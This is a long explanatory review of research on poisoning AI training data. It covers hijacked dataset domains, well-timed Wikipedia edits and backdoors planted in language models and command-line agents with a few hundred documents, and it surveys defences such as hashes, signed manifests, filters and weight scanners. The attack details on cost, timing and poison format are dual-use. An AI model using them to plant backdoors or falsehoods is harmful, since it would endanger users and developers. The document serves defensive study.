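Poisoning a link affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. To find out whether people were still downloading the ten datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each one, recorded the requests they received for a year, and answered every request with an error message. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on their domains, and if those addresses made up at least half of its requests to the domains. By this measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

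They also simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing only pictures on domains they could have bought for $1,000. Each attack replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset. Ten attacks tried to make the trained model put a chosen picture in the class the attacker wanted, and six succeeded. Another ten tried to make a safety filter built on such a model flag a harmless picture as unsuitable, and nine succeeded. All 20 attacks shared one training run to save money, so the dataset contained about 20,000 replaced pictures.

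Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out this attack. In Conceptual Captions 3M, only one of the larger domains had changed both its owner and its pictures, and it belonged to a speculator showing adverts. They also found nothing malicious in a sample of several thousand domains in LAION-400M. The search could have missed an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain. Carlini and colleagues never poisoned a published dataset or edited a Wikipedia article themselves, although *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists Wikipedia and LAION among prominent real-world cases of poisoning.

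### Edits captured in a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live pages and instead publishes full snapshots, which developers use as training text. Moderators often revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. The English edition starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and copies articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. An attacker can therefore predict when an article will be copied, usually to within about half an hour, and make a malicious edit shortly before. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

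They estimated the risk from 18 months of public edit records. A malicious edit fails if it is made after the page is copied for the snapshot, or if a moderator reverts it before then. Assuming that edits failed whenever the timing was uncertain, they calculated that 6.5% of well-timed edits would end up in the English snapshot.

This figure makes more sense as the success rate of a single edit, about one in 15, than as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, which is how people often quote it. To poison that share, the attacker would have to edit every article, and Wikipedia's rate limits and bans would prevent that. An attack on a language model may need only a few hundred poisoned documents, which at that rate would take several thousand edits. The attacker could improve the odds by trying the same article repeatedly or choosing articles that few people watch.

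Of 35 other language editions of Wikipedia, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The median success rate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Multilingual models also tend to rely on Wikipedia more heavily than English models.

Wikipedia could make the timing harder to exploit by copying articles in random order. Suppose a snapshot takes 24 hours and moderators need 2.5 hours on average to catch a bad edit. An edit made at an arbitrary moment is then live for about 2.5 of the 24 hours when its article might be copied, so it has roughly a 10% chance of entering the snapshot. This figure isn't comparable to the 6.5%, because the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate, while the 2.5-hour average includes a minority of edits that survive for a very long time.

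It would probably help more if Wikipedia copied an article, held the copy for a day, and applied only the corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Moderators revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism as a five-minute one. Subtle edits that look valid to a human reader would still get through. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshots' weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to them.

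### Comparing hashes

The defence against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Carlini and colleagues recommend SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. At collection, the maintainer computes the hash h = H(x) of each picture x and publishes h with the link. At download, a program computes H(x′) for the picture x′ that arrives and discards the picture unless H(x′) = h.

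The comparison also rejects pictures with harmless changes. Websites often resize, crop and recompress their pictures, which changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues still had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018. When they downloaded the dataset again in 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. If the other 1.8 million had changed for innocent reasons, as the researchers' search for hijacked domains suggests, the check had a false positive rate of about 62%.

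Perceptual hashes, such as those supplied with COYO-700M, are similar for similar-looking pictures, so a check that uses them tolerates small changes. However, the check offers little protection against an attacker who knows about it, because the attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's.

A matching SHA-256 hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the maintainer recorded the hash, not that the file was harmless at the time. If a domain gets a new owner during a year of collection, the maintainer may record the hash of a poisoned picture, and every later copy of that picture will pass the check. Likewise, a Wikipedia snapshot that contains bad edits will still match its hash. The hash must also cover the picture itself. LAION had published hashes of its web addresses and captions, which stay the same when someone replaces the picture at an address.

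Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem, and six now come with SHA-256 hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

These hashes protect only people who choose to check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one script per dataset could check them. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one.

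Peer reviewers objected that the attack reveals no new flaw in security methods because it works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked this protection. They compared their work to research on other attacks with well-known defences that programmers often fail to use.

### Signatures and lineage records

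Someone who breaks into a maintainer's server can replace both a picture and its published hash. A signed manifest makes this much harder. The maintainer lists every file with its hash and signs the list with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If an intruder changes an entry, the signature is no longer valid, and the intruder can't make a new one without the private key.

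The signature identifies who vouched for the list, but a dishonest or deceived maintainer can still sign poisoned data. A maintainer can also give different signed lists to different people. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest publishing the lists in a public log, as certificate authorities do with the certificates that identify websites.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends that each person who revises a dataset sign the revision. It also recommends that the owner keep a signed record that people can add to but not rewrite. An organisation that resizes a picture should store the result as a new entry with a note of the change. The new file then has its own valid hash, so the organisation's own edits don't cause false alarms, though changes by outside websites still can.

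A lineage record lists an individual example's source, the account that submitted it, the date and every later alteration. *SetGo* (2026) describes software that records each transformation of a scientific dataset in a standard format and links the dataset to the models trained on it. If a source turns out to be malicious, the owner can use such records to find everything it supplied and every model that may need retraining. Content credentials serve a similar purpose for photographs and video by attaching signed information about a file's origin and edits. According to the NSA guidance, these credentials can't establish whether the content is true.

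### Testing the data one source at a time

Provenance can also help a defender find poison, because poisoned examples from one source often come from the same attacker. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) group the data by source, such as the device or account that sent it. For each group, the defender trains one model on all the data and another on everything except that group, then compares their accuracy on a small trusted set. The defender drops the group if the model trained without it is more accurate. Testing whole groups makes the harm easier to see and requires far fewer training runs than RONI, the check from the spam experiments, which tests messages one at a time.

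The method can work without trusted data, but the defender must then keep a group from influencing its own test. Baracaldo and colleagues put half of each group into a training set and half into an evaluation set, and remove the group under test from both. In their small simulation, removing a poisoned source from the training set alone moved the model's decision boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, much nearer the true value of 0. But measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation set still contained that source's false labels, so some correct predictions counted as errors. When they removed the source from the evaluation set as well, accuracy rose to 93%. This correction requires knowing which evaluation examples came from the source.

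Their main experiments used trusted data and simulated sensors that contributed to a two-class model. In one, poisoning 200 of 1,000 training points cut accuracy by about 20 percentage points. With 280 trusted points, grouping restored accuracy almost to the level of a model trained without poison. With fewer than 120, grouping was no better than doing nothing. They also varied the share of compromised devices. The following results are for devices that sent 50 points each. "Calibrated RONI" is a later version of the spam check.

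| Devices compromised | Accuracy with no defence | Calibrated RONI | Grouping by device | Poison perfectly removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 40% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 73.8% | 92.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

With 10% of devices compromised, grouping did slightly more harm than good, probably because each mistake discarded 50 clean points. At higher levels, it kept the model useful when the undefended model did no better than random guessing. The advantage is less certain once half the devices are compromised. In another series of experiments, with 100 points per device, neither method helped at that level.

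The groups in these tests were ideal for the defender, since a compromised device sent only poison and an honest one sent none. An attacker can make the poison harder to detect by spreading it over many sources. If two devices supply 100 poisoned points each, dropping one removes half the poison and should noticeably improve accuracy, but if 200 accounts supply one point each, dropping one leaves 199, and the change in accuracy is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that sources act independently and leave collusion to future work.

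A defender can respond by grouping data by something the attacker finds harder to vary. If a flaw in one firmware version let the attacker into many sensors, grouping by firmware would put the poisoned data back in one group. Web accounts and domains are easier to multiply than sensors. Baracaldo and colleagues also propose starting with a model trained only on trusted data and adding one source at a time. This might work better when most of the other data is poisoned, but they didn't test it.

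Even if the data is grouped well, comparing accuracy on ordinary inputs would miss most backdoors, as RONI does. The experiments tested only attacks meant to make the model unusable.

### How well datasets record their origins

All of these methods need records, but many datasets have few. According to *SIEVE* (2025), which proposes certificates for datasets of computer code, an audit of 7,433 dataset descriptions on the sharing site Hugging Face found that only 30.9% of dataset repositories had a non-empty description. Those repositories accounted for 95% of downloads, so most downloads come with some documentation. But uploaders write the descriptions themselves, so an attacker can write a convincing one for a poisoned dataset.

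Records of which datasets a model was trained on are often missing too. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined about 152,000 Hugging Face models, made up of those with at least one "like" and the earlier models they came from. They could link only about 40,000 (26%) to an identifiable training dataset, even counting datasets listed for an earlier model in the chain. Of the models trained on datasets with a complete licence and copyright notice, only 27.6% kept the notice. The audit concerned copyright, but the same gaps would make it harder to find the models affected by a poisoned dataset.

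Specialised collections can be just as poorly documented. *VIDS* (2026), which proposes a standard for medical imaging data, gave four widely available datasets an average score of 0.4 out of 5 for provenance. Three of the four had no record of where individual annotations came from. The scores are low partly because the datasets were judged against a standard that their creators did not have.

Records of where data came from also get lost over time. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) traced the origins of datasets in the UCR archive, a collection used to test classifiers on measurements taken over time. Some links to the original donors no longer worked, and the paper recovered what it could from the Internet Archive. It treated a link to an unrelated resource as evidence of weak provenance, and counted a fluent but unsupported account of a dataset's origin as a defect.

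Good records can help a developer decide which data to admit. For part of *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large collection of openly licensed text, the developers used manually checked records to select datasets with open licences and recognised public-domain sources, and to exclude text written by models. They were mainly concerned with copyright, but admitting only known sources also gives an attacker fewer places to plant text.

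### Official guidance and the EU's AI Act

The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners adopts most of Carlini and colleagues' recommendations. It recommends that curators publish a hash for every item and periodically download their own data again to check for changes, and that users discard any item that fails the hash check. For crowdsourced sites, it recommends random or delayed snapshots.

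Data crawled from the open web is harder to protect, because no trusted original exists to hash. The agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker would then need to control many sites, but the rule would also exclude genuine material that appears in only one place. The guidance advises organisations that lack the resources to check crawled data not to use it until better trust infrastructure exists.

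Its advice on detecting poison by content is less specific. It recommends anomaly detection before training, but calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor". It also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but this can fail. Clarke and colleagues strengthened a backdoor by adding correctly labelled digits.

The guidance is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act will impose legal requirements on some systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says that high-risk AI systems must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data, but it doesn't prescribe any particular check. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Act deals with general-purpose models separately, in Article 55. The clause that names data poisoning therefore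 doesn't directly cover the models that depend most on web-scale data.

Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amendment has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit, and to August 2028 for systems covered by existing product-safety law. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites delays in preparing the technical standards that would show companies how to comply.

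## A few hundred poisoned documents in pretraining text

Developers usually have no trusted record to check open-web text against, so it matters how much of that text an attacker has to plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in every size of model they tested, regardless of how much clean text the model trained on. Researchers used to express the amount an attacker needs as a share of the training data, often 0.1%, which made larger models look safer because they train on more text. At 0.1%, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens (words or parts of words) in a training set of 260 billion.

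### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset size, with between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and repeated every version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

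The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens, and the documents were at random positions in the training data. To measure the result, Souly and colleagues let each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. For a text of T tokens, perplexity is

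exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 50 means the text is as unpredictable, on average, as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an increase of more than 50 as a success, because by then the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training.

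The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016% of the data

For the 600-million-parameter model on its standard 12 billion tokens, the same documents were 0.0035% of the data. Although the share differed by a factor of more than 20, the backdoor worked about equally well and took hold after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in each model. As with the coloured square on images, clean examples barely affect the weights that respond to the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may partly offset the smaller share of poisoned data.

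"Near-constant" is a fair but loose description, because the experiment tried only three amounts of poison. The true threshold could be 110 documents for one model size and 240 for another. Nobody has repeated the experiment at the scale of commercial models, which are far larger than 13 billion parameters.

A second experiment used a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, except that packing many of them into the same training batch raised the number needed. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and that packing examples together reduces the number of updates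 they produce. An attacker who publishes on the web can't control the batches, and the poisoned examples would normally be scattered across them.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples made little difference to the number of poisoned ones required. They fitted a formula to the attack success rate,

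ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Solving it for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The formula is only a summary of the tested range, and Souly and colleagues warn that quite different ones would fit about as well.

They repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had more effect than a hundredfold change in the amount of clean data. In the set of 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

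*Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that passes on a preference through fine-tuning data. The attack's strength depends on the share of examples that are poisoned rather than the number.

### What clean training removes

Developers usually fine-tune and safety-train a model before releasing it, and either step might erase a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the attack success rate fell slowly. It started at nearly 100% however they had mixed in the poison, but how fast it fell depended on the mixing method. In the Llama experiments, poison placed at the start of fine-tuning had almost no effect after 100,000 clean examples.

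They also simulated safety training by fine-tuning the language-switching models on German questions with English answers. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%, and on Pythia, 2,000 brought it close to zero. But this training targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against. Souly and colleagues left open whether a pretraining backdoor would survive realistic later training. Earlier studies had conflicting results, and the one that found backdoors lasted longest in large models had planted them after pretraining.

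### Backdoors in command-line agents

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the study that 凤凰网 reported on, answered part of that question. Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text each. They then trained the models, entirely on clean data, to be command-line agents, which carry out requests by issuing text commands to a computer. This later training used about 144,000 example answers, then about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers about safety, and finally 200 reinforcement learning tasks in which the agent was rewarded for commands that worked.

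The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker can change that script at any time, so a single memorised command lets them run any code on the user's machine.

Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a sequence of characters that ordinary text doesn't contain, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page or a support ticket. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. People who work with that company's systems would type such paths themselves, so the attacker wouldn't have to do anything more. The backdoor activated just as often on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents.

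They tested about 1,000 prompts for each trigger and generated 32 answers per prompt. They counted a prompt as a success if any answer contained the attacker's command, because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The table also gives the success rate for a single attempt. Both rates are for models with 0.1% poisoned data, measured after all the clean training and averaged over three runs.

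| Model size | Everyday trigger, at least 1 of 32 | Everyday trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, at least 1 of 32 | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

With the everyday trigger, the largest agent ran the attacker's command about half the time. The rare trigger was much less reliable, and its successes were concentrated on a few prompts. In the strongest of the three runs, it worked in 4.0% of attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 1 − (1 − 0.04)³², or 73%, of prompts would have had at least one success in 32 attempts. Only 20% did, so the backdoor fired repeatedly on some prompts and apparently never on most of the others.

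The clean training hardly weakened the backdoor in the largest model. With the everyday trigger, the 32-attempt rate was 92.0% after the example answers, 91.3% after the safety pairs and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. None of this clean data contradicted the planted rule, whereas the German questions with English answers that Souly and colleagues used did.

The form of the poison mattered a great deal. The results in the table come from documents that state the rule as a fact in ordinary prose styles, such as those of manuals and forum answers. Hu and colleagues also tried imitation transcripts in which an assistant meets the trigger and replies with the command. After the same later training, the transcripts produced 32-attempt rates of only 3.2% and 0.0% in the largest model. The researchers suggest that the model learns a habit of response from the transcripts, which clean conversations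 overwrite, but that it learns a belief from the prose and later acts on it as an agent. The prose is also harder to filter out than the transcripts.

Larger models were more vulnerable on average, even though all three sizes received the same amount of poison. Individual runs varied widely. With the everyday trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's 32-attempt rate ranged from 24% to 84%.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that model size had the opposite effect on a different kind of poison. They planted short texts that favoured one company over a rival in the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples. The smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference, while the one with 709 million parameters kept less than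 15%. This poison had no trigger, and perhaps clean training interferes more with a general preference, which affects many answers, than with a rule about one rare situation. The models were also small, and neither study tested the other's kind of poison.

### Putting the two studies on one scale

Souly and colleagues report the number of poisoned documents, while Hu and colleagues mostly report the poisoned share of the training data. Poison made up 0.1% of the agents' 100 billion training tokens, or about 100 million tokens, which is roughly 240 times the 420,000 used to plant the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues also used shorter poisoned documents. In their runs with less poison, 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens, which is about 200 tokens per document.

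| Backdoor and model | Documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 13 billion | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | works, before any later training |
| Agent, everyday trigger, 4 billion | 250 | about 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0% |
| Agent, rare trigger, 4 billion | 2,500 | about 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| Agent, rare trigger, 4 billion | 50,000 | about 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% |
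| Agent, rare trigger, 4 billion | about 500,000 | about 100 million | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| Agent, everyday trigger, 4 billion | about 500,000 | about 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% |

The agent results are 32-attempt rates, measured after all the later training. The 1.4% rate corresponds to 0.07% of single attempts. That result and the others below 0.1% poison each come from a single run. Random variation between runs probably explains why 2,500 documents seemed to work better than 50,000. Hu and colleagues planted 250 documents in the pretraining data of five models of various sizes, and none of the resulting agents produced the command.

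The agent backdoor barely worked with about as many poisoned tokens as the gibberish attack needed. Its behaviour is harder to learn, since the model has to write one exact command, and it had to survive training that the gibberish backdoor never faced. The 250-document result holds for gibberish in models of up to 13 billion parameters, measured before fine-tuning, so the popular summary that 250 documents can poison any language model goes further than the evidence. Nobody has established how many documents it takes to plant a dangerous behaviour that lasts in a finished product, or whether that number is also constant across model sizes. Hu and colleagues tested nothing between 250 documents and the full 0.1% for the everyday trigger on the 4-billion-parameter model.

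### Filtering the text before training

A filter with a false positive rate of 1%, run over the 260 billion tokens, would remove 2.6 billion clean tokens. Even if it also caught all 420,000 poisoned tokens, they would make up only about 0.016% of the removed text. Nobody could read through that much text to learn whether an attack had taken place.

A developer could still delete it all unread, and with the gibberish attack this might be enough. Since 100 documents failed to plant the backdoor, a filter would only have to catch 150 of the 250. The attacker can respond by planting more. To leave no more than 100 of N documents, the filter needs a detection rate of at least

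1 − 100/N

which is 60% for 250 documents, 96% for 2,500 and 99.6% for 25,000.

Developers already discard most of the text they collect, but their filters judge quality, and poisoned text can be of good quality. Graf and colleagues simulated planting comments on web pages and ran the pages through filters from a recent open model's pipeline. Of the pages whose planted comments survived text extraction, 28.8% passed rules on features such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the tests for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality classifier, which left 5.5%. This was not significantly different from the 7.2% that passed with their original comments. The filters removed most pages but did not single out the poisoned ones. After allowing for pages that don't take comments, an attacker would have to try to plant comments on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages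 into the training set.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran three published sets of poisoned text and code, along with the clean version of each example, through copies of four public filtering pipelines. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some comparisons more of the poisoned versions survived. One set contained film reviews with a rare word as the trigger. A perplexity filter removed a few more of the poisoned reviews than of the clean ones, but the published pipelines don't include one. The three sets were designed for attacks on fine-tuning and other specialised training, so they are only a rough guide to poison written for pretraining.

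A perplexity filter would probably work well against Souly and colleagues' documents, since hundreds of random tokens in a row are about as unpredictable as text can be. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting web text with a language model before training removed the gibberish but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. The documents that worked best on the agents give a filter much less to detect, because they are fluent, vary in style and subject, and, with the everyday trigger, contain no strange string. But Hu and colleagues added them to a corpus that had already been filtered, so it is unknown how many would have survived filtering.

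Anomaly detectors also often miss poison in much smaller datasets. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones about mathematics, a far higher concentration of poison than in any of the pretraining attacks. The paper tested three text anomaly detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which were ordinary questions and answers on the same subject.

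Testing the model's abilities doesn't reveal the poison either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. Once fully trained as agents, they chose the right command name 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. On prompts without a trigger, the poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of answers.

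### Scanning a finished model

Poisoned documents that get past the filters might still be detectable in the finished model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that looks for triggers in a model's weights without knowing them in advance. It relies on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data, and that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples best.

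The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write whatever follows. It does this with 510 different sampling settings, and a backdoored model often reproduces whole poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner then collects fragments that recur across these outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers. It puts each candidate x in front of a few harmless prompts p and computes

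L(x) = average over p of [ γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p) ]

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others, and backdoored models tend to handle a trigger separately from the prompt around it. H is based on how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, which drops when a trigger forces a fixed answer. D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains. A real trigger should make all three low. Finally, the scanner tries out the ten candidates with the lowest scores and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the model's answers enough.

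A check that searches for the trigger doesn't have to recover it exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, although for one of these the trigger it found didn't resemble the real one. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger either hadn't stood out in the leaked text or hadn't ranked in the top ten. An earlier scanner called BAIT found a smaller share of the backdoors in each family of models where Bullwinkel and colleagues could compare the two. Another scanner, ICLScan, did worse than BAIT even when they specified what the backdoor did.

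Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, since zero errors in 13 is compatible with a true rate of about 20%. If the rate were 1% and one model in 1,000 on a public download site had a backdoor, the scanner would still raise about 11 false alarms for every backdoor it found. That may be manageable, since the scanner also supplies a candidate trigger that a person can try out.

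A larger uncertainty is whether the scanner would work on backdoors like those in the pretraining studies. Its tests covered only backdoors created by fine-tuning on sets with many poisoned conversations. The marker that opens a user's message naturally draws out such conversations, but it may not draw out a few hundred manuals and forum posts from among billions of tokens. The last stage also needs a way to measure the bad behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built measures for only two kinds, fixed answers and insecure code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on fixed answers, may miss other types of backdoor and needs access to the model's files. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

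Triggers that are topics rather than fixed strings look particularly hard to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responded to people obsessed with a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The test left out the scanner's later stages, but those stages can only use the texts that sampling produces.

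Two studies have examined the internals of models backdoored during pretraining, using harmless triggers that switch the output to another language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) most involved in handling the trigger with the ten most involved in handling language in general. The reported overlap works out to between three and six heads, depending on the model. The backdoor relies largely on components the model needs anyway, so a defender can't simply remove those heads.

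In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found internal features that reliably activated when the prompt contained a trigger. Switching most of them off rarely stopped the language change, though switching off some features later in the model's processing did. A developer could monitor such features to detect triggers while the model is in use. But Antoun and colleagues knew the triggers and could compare prompts with and without them, which the owner of a suspect model can't do until a tool like the scanner has found a candidate trigger.

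Hu and colleagues put more trust in checking what an agent is about to do. The agent has to issue a command before it can do harm, whatever the trigger or the source of the poison. Running the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions, or asking a person to approve risky commands, can stop the attack even if nobody has found the backdoor. This protects agents better than chatbots, because a chatbot can repeat a planted falsehood without issuing a command that could be blocked.

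## False medical claims in pretraining text

Poisoned pretraining text can do harm without a trigger, because a model that learns a false medical claim may repeat it to anyone who asks about the subject. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine*. They replaced a small part of a standard pretraining corpus with false medical articles, trained models on the altered corpus, and had clinicians judge the models' output.

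### From web pages to harmful answers

Alber and colleagues searched the Pile, a public corpus of text from 22 sources, for 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They found over 14 million mentions, in about 4.5% of the documents, as TechSpot reports. They then separated sources with some editorial control, such as the PubMed database of medical research, from sources like web crawls, where anyone can add text by publishing a page. A little over a quarter of the mentions came from sources without editorial control.

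GPT-3.5 wrote the false articles, producing 150,000 in 24 hours. According to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, an attacker would only have to put such articles online, and could hide them in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display.

Alber and colleagues trained models from scratch, with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters. A summary by NYU Langone, the lead researchers' hospital, reads as if they had poisoned GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. The models continued short medical prompts, and clinicians judged whether each passage could harm a patient, without knowing which model had written it. In the first experiments, the researchers poisoned one of the three fields at a time. In later ones, they used only vaccine misinformation, and much less of it.

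| Text replaced | Subject | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text | one of the three fields | more harmful answers, including on medical topics the attack had not targeted |
| 0.01% of the training data | vaccines | over 10% of answers wrong |
| 0.001% of the training data | vaccines | over 7% of answers wrong |
| 0.001% of 100 billion tokens | vaccines | harmful content up 4.8% |

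The second and third results come from press accounts, which don't include a clean model's error rate. These results may be increases over a clean model, like the 4.8%. Tangermann quotes the 4.8% figure from the study in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, and it is the best measure of the poison's effect. The evidence for it is fairly weak. Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, gives a P value of 0.038, so a difference at least that large would appear about once in 26 tries even if the poison did nothing. He also notes that the study used only one training dataset.

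One million poisoned tokens took 2,000 articles and cost $5. Alber and colleagues estimated that poisoning the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This estimate assumes that an attacker needs to poison the same share of the training data, 0.001%, whatever its size.

### Why the share may matter here

That assumption seems to be wrong for backdoors, since Souly and colleagues needed about 250 poisoned documents at every model size they tested. But their result may not apply to false medical claims. Clean text hardly ever contains a backdoor's trigger, whereas the corpus will contain accurate articles about vaccines that can counteract a false claim about them.

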